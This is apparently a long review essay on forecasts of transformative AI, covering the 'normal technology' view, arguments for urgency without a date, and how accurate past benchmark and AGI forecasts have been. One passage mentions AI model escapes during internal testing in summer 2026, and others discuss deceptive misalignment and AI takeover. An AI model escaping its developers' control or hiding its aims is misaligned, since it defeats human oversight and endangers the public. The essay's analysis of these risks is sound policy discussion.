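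They are also more careful than Mock, who calls the doomers' predictions "nearly without exception, wrong". Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like is a clear exception. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) found its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that Kokotajlo was right about the technology but say, as he has conceded, that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

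The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the Princeton researchers' explanation for AI's slow spread. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities", arguing that firms have not adopted AI more widely because it still lacks abilities they need. He and the Princeton researchers can therefore draw opposite conclusions about the future from the same disappointing productivity figures. Better AI could quickly remove the obstacle if Patel is right, but it will leave most of the obstacles in place if they are regulation, habit and the structure of organisations.

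Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis could be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. They still doubt that self-improvement would produce superintelligence, because an AI system cannot overcome obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself.

Separately, they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show its true probability to be zero. They argue that a system that took instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. A system that deliberately hid its aims might pass those early tests, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

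According to the newsletter's summary of their view, risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The escapes of summer 2026 challenge this claim because they happened during internal testing. One could reply that giving a model the means to reach outside computers is a form of deployment. But under that definition, a company could deploy a model before the public or a regulator knows it exists.

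Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that slow diffusion offers little protection against deliberate misuse. Their optimism about cyberattacks depends instead on defenders using the same tools as attackers. Defenders have long used automated programs to find software flaws at a scale no human could match, and to fix them before attackers could exploit them. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

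They would respond by building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, that means helping poorly defended institutions find and fix their weaknesses. For biological weapons, it includes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

The main alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licences and bans on freely downloadable models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this might help contain a superintelligence, but argue that if AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on a few companies. They estimate that the most capable models are only months ahead of publicly available ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of these capabilities only briefly unless governments kept tightening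 them.

They are especially wary of emergency measures that restrict companies before any harm has occurred and bypass the usual lawmaking process. They cite the official designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as one example of excessive government control. Marcus and Mock blame the warnings for making the government covetous, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the powers it might claim in the name of safety.

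Governments have done little to build resilience, which is a practical weakness of the approach. Building it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a handful of companies by executive action. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's record "underwhelming" and warn that unless it invests heavily in resilience, it will resort to the extraordinary measures they want to avoid.

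## The case for urgency without a date

Resilience takes years to build, so even people who expect AI to change society slowly have a reason to start early. A third group argues that the case for preparing never depended on a date. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told the journalist Garrison Lovely that concern about AI "isn't about imminence". Lovely interviewed 20 people working on AI safety and governance in late 2025, and reports in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that most had moved their timelines slightly later over the previous year but still thought the work was urgent.

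People hold this view for different reasons. Some note that even the late forecasts are now fairly early. Others say that nobody can justify a narrow range of dates, or that not knowing when transformative AI will arrive is no reason to relax.

### When "long" came to mean twenty years

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, bases her argument for urgency on the sceptics' own dates. She recalls that before ChatGPT, 10 or 20 years still counted as a "short" timeline. People who thought human-level AI might arrive within that time wanted to start preparing at once, because preparation could take that long. Their opponents saw no sign of such AI arriving in the next 30 years or so, and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions.

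Toner thinks both positions made sense at the time. But many of the best-known sceptics now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, so they have accepted the premise on which the other side once based its case for preparation.

To show how much has changed, Toner points to an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing that the chance of advanced AI arriving by 2036 was more than 10%. Holden Karnofsky wrote the post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when his foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make AI risk a major priority. He was only fairly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 10% or more, though he was highly confident that it would be at least 1%. He relied heavily on undocumented conversations with a few researchers, including Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic. Ten years after the post, Ord,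 whose dates are late by the standards of people who work on AI risk, gives even odds of transformative AI by 2038.

The same post shows that the forecast affected how much money and effort AI risk received, even though the basic concern didn't depend on the forecast. Karnofsky wrote that without a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, the foundation would probably still have worked on the problem but given it lower priority.

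Forecasters may also agree less than Toner suggests. One reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked recently whether AI might soon replace them. One answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but added that people in technology might not know much physics. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for the automation of all tasks was close to Toner's range, but the median for all occupations fell in the next century.

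Toner's conclusion can hold despite some of this disagreement, because she would still want action if AGI were expected much later. Obsolete reports that she told Lovely that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, "We should have a lot of people working on this."

A twenty-year deadline is a good reason to start preparing, but a poor one for emergency powers. Toner accordingly proposes better ways to measure what AI systems can do, understand how they work and control them; independent testing; more technical expertise in government; and international agreement on safety. In another essay four days later, Toner (2025) rejected nonproliferation as a response to AI misuse. She favoured using the "adaptation buffers" between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

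### Why Ord's range is so wide

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that we should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution, which spreads probability over many years and includes both the early and the late dates.

Ord's first argument is about how much weight to give other people's views. Well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence and rules of thumb, disagree about AI timelines by decades. Anyone who settles on a narrow range must think these other people are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. But when someone disagrees with an equally well-informed person, Ord says, the other person is right half the time.

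Ord's second argument is that the experts' own forecasts are already broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped substantially. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to use a mixture of the three, averaging their probabilities for each date. For example, if three forecasters put the chance of arrival by 2032 at 60%, 30% and 9%, an equal mixture gives 33%. By March 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier.

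The first argument is weaker if the experts aren't independent. Many of them read the same blogs and watch the same benchmarks, so a cluster of similar forecasts may contain less information than it appears to. Someone who has studied the question for years might also reasonably doubt that everyone else's opinion deserves as much weight as their own. But these objections don't support any particular narrow range, and they don't affect the second argument.

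Ord's range of 3 to 100 years includes about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. He kept his 2038 median in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 conversation with Robert Wiblin. He doubted that companies could keep increasing their computing power at the same rate, because some of the earlier growth came from diverting existing chip production to AI. He thought that recent leaps had mostly come in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer and the model can try again. An AI that learned to run a profitable café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Even so, he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

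Expert opinion had swung sharply in the months before that interview. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Robert Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video about why experts' timelines had grown longer, and that opinion was already moving back by the time he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. A government that planned around the median forecast would have had reason to relax and then hurry again within about a year. If it had planned around Ord's range instead, it would have had reason to make much smaller changes both times.

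### Szilard's undated warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are certain that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal, but they decline to predict when it will arrive. They think a person can foresee a technology and its importance without knowing its date. Their example, in the book's online supplement *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, is the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

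They also argue that if we don't know when AI will arrive, we don't know that it is far off. Forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so that July. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop, about two months before the Wright brothers flew.

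All these forecasters underestimated the speed of progress, but Moravec and Hinton overestimated it. Errors in both directions support the claim in *If Anyone Builds It* that dates are unreliable, but unreliable dates alone do not make a problem urgent. When the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, nobody knew how far away it was, yet a crash programme to prepare for one would have been premature.

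The case for a substantial chance of early arrival is much stronger now than it was in 1965. Karnofsky tried to set a minimum for that chance with his 10% figure. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar claim when they cite the speed of recent progress and the growing number of worried researchers. An argument for urgency therefore still needs a rough forecast, even if it doesn't predict a year.

The comparison with Szilard is also imperfect because he had worked out the nuclear chain reaction that would make a bomb possible, whereas researchers still disagree about whether today's methods can lead to superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in If Anyone Builds It, independently of the comparison, that there is a strong chance nobody will know the date until it is too late for countries to act together. If so, a government that waits for experts to agree may never get a signal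 in time to act.

### Ord's advice to policymakers

In the Forethought essay, Ord similarly warns policymakers against waiting. He expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when there will be time only for "knee-jerk responses". A minister who postpones a decision until the evidence is clear is in effect choosing a blunt, last-minute measure.

He also warns against treating a wide range of dates as permission to pick the most convenient one, which he fears many ministers would do. If experts tell a mayor that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor isn't entitled to assume it won't erupt just because the experts also find that credible.

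*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* extends the volcano example. The town needs an evacuation plan because the volcano might erupt within a year, before there is time to build earthworks that would divert the lava. But if the town only plans an evacuation and the eruption comes ten years later, it will have wasted a decade in which it could have built the earthworks, so it should do both.

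Ord's distinction between hedging and betting rests on the same reasoning. Hedging against early arrival means giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies, because the world would be least prepared for it. Betting on early arrival means acting as though it will happen. Suppose a foundation thinks AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Spending 40% of its budget on projects that would be useful only in that case might be a sensible hedge, but spending 95% would be a bet.

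Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet, though he admits it is hard to see everything they are working on.

A bet on early arrival also assumes that the world will look much as it does now. Ord points out in the Forethought essay that by 2035 different companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and mass unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. By then, a plan designed around one president or company could be useless, and a proposal that looks politically impossible today could have become feasible.

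In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence even though his range of possible arrival dates is wide. He says nobody has shown that superintelligence is safe or established the right to build it, and that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. This argument is about what people may impose on others, so it applies in any year. Timing does affect how much a moratorium would restrict, though. A ban on superintelligence itself would restrict very little while nobody can build it, but the limits on computing power that Ord is also considering could slow useful work long before then.

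### Choosing priorities without a date

A forecast that runs from 3 years to 100 can seem useless to anyone with a limited budget. A foundation has to choose between funding a doctoral programme and an emergency plan, and a legislature may have time for only one AI bill. Each choice works better for some arrival dates than others, even if nobody mentions a year.

Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, agrees with Ord about broad timelines but tentatively recommends planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster thinks AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. He argues that fewer people will have had a chance to help if AI comes early, and that the near future is easier to predict. People who prepare for early arrival can also change their plans if it doesn't happen. Two considerations favor planning for a later date: today's junior researchers will have more influence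 then, and some international agreements need many steps that cannot all happen at once.

Delaney's rule doesn't settle the argument over dates. The 30th percentile falls in about 2029 on Kokotajlo's March 2026 figures and somewhere between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's. Their milestones differ slightly, but the gap is still large for anyone planning a five-year project.

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor propose a fuller method in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They multiply the probability of each arrival date by the leverage of a particular kind of work, meaning the good it could do if AI came then. They compare futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable for 2027, while teaching students about AI risk or supporting early-career politicians makes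 more sense for the later dates.

MacAskill and Taylor conclude that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research is automated in 2 to 10 years, and that efforts to improve a future in which humans keep control probably have the most if that takes longer. In one step of the calculation, they estimate that avoiding a takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, partly because a slower transition would give institutions more time to prevent a few people from seizing power. They call the note rough, and such numbers are at least as hard to estimate as arrival dates. A broad forecast can guide spending under this method, but only for someone willing to make these further guesses.

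People who think AI is one to four years away object more directly that slow preparations won't be finished in time. Kokotajlo's median in March 2026 was 2030, so on his forecast a five-year project begun that month would probably finish too late. Ord would give it about a four-in-five chance of finishing in time. Both forecasts cover a wide range of dates, but they disagree about the next five years, which matter most for this choice.

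Those who expect early arrival also argue that their work will still be useful if AI comes later. The Forethought note partly supports this, since researchers who work on urgent problems now can move on to others. But according to the note, some long-term work suffers if it is delayed. Delaney's example is community building, which nobody can rush at the end.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord accepts that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages, including how few people do it. But he wants governments and the safety community as a whole to cover every plausible period while individuals specialise. He thinks someone well placed to act this year should do so, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up because AI might come first, since that risk is often too small to outweigh the benefits of a slow project. People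 who lose years of work because AI did come first may feel like a "chump", he says, but that wouldn't make their original decision wrong.

A large foundation can divide its work like this more easily than a legislature with one bill to pass. Governments may also fail to act on any forecast. Wiblin told Ord that some officials already have short or broad timelines, yet these seem to have almost no effect on what their governments do. He put this down to how hard it is for large institutions to change direction quickly.

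## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Calling the work urgent requires at least a rough forecast, even from people who refuse to name a year, so the accuracy of past AI forecasts matters. In the field's first decades, its leading figures expected human-level AI much too soon. Since 2021, most forecasters who put numbers on AI progress have underestimated how fast it would be, although several famous predictions still expected too much too soon.

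### Early predictions of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', and predictions that had already failed were similar to those that could still come true. This is a reason to be wary of any forecast of "about twenty years", including the forecasts of 10 to 20 years that Toner now hears from sceptics. But today's forecasters have many more measurements of progress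 to extrapolate from than Simon's generation had.

Researchers did better with narrower abilities. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when machines would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about seven years later and judged them "just right" overall. By then, AI had begun writing school essays but had not mastered laundry folding or the video game Angry Birds. An overall judgment can hide individual predictions that were much too early or much too late.

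### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for testing AI systems. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a year or two. In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. On MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the best system at the time scored 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the actual score was 50.3%.

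The forecasters had given probability distributions, which could have allowed for a surprise of this size, but the result was far out in the tail. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was also far out in the tail, at about 68% when they had expected 57%. AI improved somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos. It fell short of their forecast only on robustness, the ability to correctly classify images that someone has altered to fool it.

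The forecasters' error was partly excusable, because the MATH result came out on the day the question closed and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a separate forecast without that limit, and the score reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had considered even the Hypermind forecasts aggressive.

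Such surprises happen partly because a new technique can suddenly unlock an ability. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI models got sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Experts disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

Forecasters can learn from a surprise, though. In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts of AI performance on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for June 2023. His follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), put the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the range he expected.

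The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a larger test. In 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments), who spent four months trying to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

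Four of these were about AI: scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, and the date of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So a general skepticism about new technology doesn't explain their errors about AI.

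### The 2025 survey and the LEAP panel

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results of an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Many were junior AI professionals who followed the organisers online, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every human task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
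|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
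| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% before some respondents answered, which made that forecast easier. Respondents were still close on most of the benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the tripling that optimistic respondents expected would have produced $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

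The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is less dominated by people who expect AGI soon. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks its experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI's progress and effects. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had predicted the 2025 score almost exactly, months before Todd's forecast.

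The panel was also too cautious about time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was most of the increase the panel had expected over eight months.

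Good forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest's survey, published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. By early March, her forecast for time horizons already looked clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had stretched the leaders' six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have forecast progress well.

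Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, so a finding that AI beat expectations suits his argument. But he openly explains two of his own errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable, and if progress had slowed, people would now be calling the same forecasts hype. He had also treated progress as additive when it was closer to multiplicative. At low scores, an improvement from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

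The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences predicted when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof.

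Other forecasters were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or helping substantially, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who foresaw it. Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy" when Schmidt made it in July 2025.

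A simple count of hits and misses would distort this history. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The solution came about nine months after that deadline. McLau's forecast still gave a much better idea of what was coming than the researchers' median, which can't be marked false because it had no deadline.

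### Predictions that came too early

People who expect AI soon have also made wrong predictions, some of them badly wrong. In late 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the same date his own company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks that prediction false as well. It credits Marcus with correctly predicting that no single system would complete more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

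Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. Redwood Research concluded that the first prediction had failed, though it called the situation "somewhat complicated". By autumn 2025, AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's programmers added to the company's software, but they thought it made them only 20 to 40% faster. The share of code AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much work it saves, and Amodei's 90% prediction could have come true without much else changing.

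Hinton's mistake about radiologists was different in that he based a forecast about employment on a forecast about software. Software that reads scans well does only one part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals have kept hiring people to do the rest. Many predictions of mass unemployment from AI make the same inference.

Well-known predictions, taken alone, suggest that hype was the main problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026. Hinton's, Musk's and Amodei's had missed, as had Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only one that came true was that an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

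Todd and AI Forecast Ledger reach opposite conclusions because they score different kinds of prediction. The site collects the "loudest public predictions", which are typically that AI will do something remarkable by a certain date. Such predictions can be wrong only by being too early, whereas a predicted benchmark score can be too high or too low. People who assume that nothing will happen are seldom scored. A fair account of the last few years has to include all three groups, and it would show that far more people expected too little than too much, although those who expected too much include some of the most influential people in the industry.

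### Two forecasts for 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* makes many predictions that people can already check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each quantity's actual growth with the growth they had described, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, which means that a year of the scenario's progress was taking about 18.5 months. By July, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75%. Their team now gives a range of 70 to 90%.

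These percentages depend on the averaging method. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged categories of prediction in February, they got 58 to 66%. When they used individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they trusted this method less. They were also assessing their own forecasts, although they concluded that progress had been slower than they had predicted. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue that month at about $65 billion.

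If events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower progress than that, because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow. The favorable results so far are also for the easier part of the forecast, since the sharp acceleration of AI research that the scenario describes for 2027 has not yet been tested.

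Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 is still unresolved in December 2026. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave it about a 6% chance and said he would count it as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of three things: carry out AI research with essentially no human help, do the remote work of a typical company or laboratory in most sciences with equally little help, and automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He thought the first would be the easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies.

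Greenblatt also sketched the milestones to expect if Anthropic was right. Research engineers would work almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and AI would do almost all of their work by December. There is no public sign that any company has reached that last stage, which makes arrival by early 2027 look unlikely.

However, one of Greenblatt's reasons for doubt has weakened. He expected that, if the existing trend continued, AI would complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview did so about eight months early. Amodei's description of powerful AI also included proving unsolved mathematical theorems, which AI has now done repeatedly. Anthropic may prove wrong about the date but still be closer than most of its critics expected. It is too early to judge the forecast right or wrong.

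### Rapid progress, small economic effects

Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's observation that AI models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. The evidence on output and jobs mostly fits this. In October 2026 Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. AI assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was more than the 4% that most LEAP panellists had predicted but still a small share.

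Revenue is the exception, having grown faster than superforecasters expected. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Customers would not pay that much if they didn't find the products useful. Yet even if all of that revenue came from American customers, it would equal only about a third of 1% of US annual output, so AI companies can multiply their sales several times before national statistics change much.

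The small economic effects seen so far are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that change will be slow, but also with forecasts that AGI will arrive early. Todd wrote in the same article in which he argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Both sides predicted small effects by 2026, and their predictions differ only for later years. The median LEAP expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level when the panel answered in 2025. Much faster growth than that would be evidence against the view that adoption will take decades.

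### Why nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI

So far, forecasts of AI progress have been scored only on intermediate measures such as benchmarks and revenue. The bold predictions of AGI in 2025 have failed, but most of the serious ones are for dates still years away. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts have resolved to measure calibration.

In LEAP's latest forecast, from spring 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, put the median date at 2050. On the same condition, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a one-in-four chance by 2039. The organisers count AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that a commercially available system could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the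 cost of human labour.

Experts who give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, are giving it roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The chance would reach 50% somewhat later, probably in the 2050s or early 2060s. A newspaper that overlooked the condition and reported that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate their confidence.

Since these forecasts can't be checked yet, people judge the forecasters by their records on shorter-term questions. The available evidence gives little support to the idea that accuracy on those questions carries over to long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and views about long-term risks. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025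 questions as people who expected them later.

The same doubt applies to forecasts made by AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less conventional ones. When AGI will arrive is a very unconventional question, because there are no past cases from which to estimate a base rate.

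Long-range forecasts are also unstable. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. In a survey soon afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The definitions differ, and more people answered the second question, but the later deadline should have raised the figure.

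The form of a question can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier study that asked people how likely humans are to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were shown examples of other unlikely events. Estimates that depend this much on how the question is asked can hardly support precise calculations.

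People are also overconfident in their forecasts. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain a result, such as the best AI's rank in a programming contest in 2027. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) showed, before the results were known, that the ranges were too narrow and scattered for more than half of them to contain any one result. If people had been well calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would have contained the result.

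Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public evidence on 62 AI systems. Many forecasts assume that more computing power produces more capable AI, but only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of their training computation and a METR time horizon. Companies had stopped disclosing training computation for their most advanced closed models, and METR's results included none of the freely downloadable models. METR had also produced 73% of the measurements in the sample, so if its tasks exaggerate or understate progress, much of the evidence will be wrong in the same direction.

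Changes to a test can also distort a trend. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both its older and its newer set of tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating the new results to the old had a slope of about 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The slope would have been 1 if the change had raised or lowered every result by the same proportion. At a slope of 1.2, a result that doubles on the old tasks grows by a factor of about 2.3 on the new ones. Someone who joined the two sets of results without adjusting them could mistake part of that difference for faster progress. Seven systems are too few to measure the effect precisely, which is part of Costa's complaint.

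### What the record supports

For forecasts of AI's abilities over the next year or two, the record supports starting from the recent trend, allowing a real chance of much faster progress, and using a wider range than feels natural. A company leader's date for a technical achievement deserves some extra time, though probably less than many sceptics would add. The record gives much less reason to trust the same leader's predictions about how AI will affect jobs or daily life.

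Recent surprises are harder to interpret as evidence about AGI. If experts' forecasts for mathematics were 28 years too late, their median forecast of 2050 for AGI may also be much too late. This inference somewhat weakens late forecasts that assume AI will be slow to master hard intellectual problems, but it has little bearing on forecasts like Ege Erdil's. Epoch AI explains that Erdil and Lifland disagree partly about how much benchmarks reveal. Erdil can expect AI to pass every test on schedule and still think that most of the work towards AGI remains. Ord's point about checkable answers is another reason not to generalise from mathematics, since a year of management is usually much harder to check than a proof.

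Forecasters could make this disagreement easier to resolve by saying what they expect to see along the way. Redwood Research complained that, apart from Amodei's claim about code, Anthropic had published no predictions for early 2026 that would show whether it was on course for 2027. Predictions on which the two sides differ would be the most useful, such as how much faster AI makes a research team or how many remote jobs a company stops filling. Costa adds that forecasters should state exactly which version of a test they are relying on and fix the scoring method in advance. Otherwise both sides can explain almost any result after the fact.

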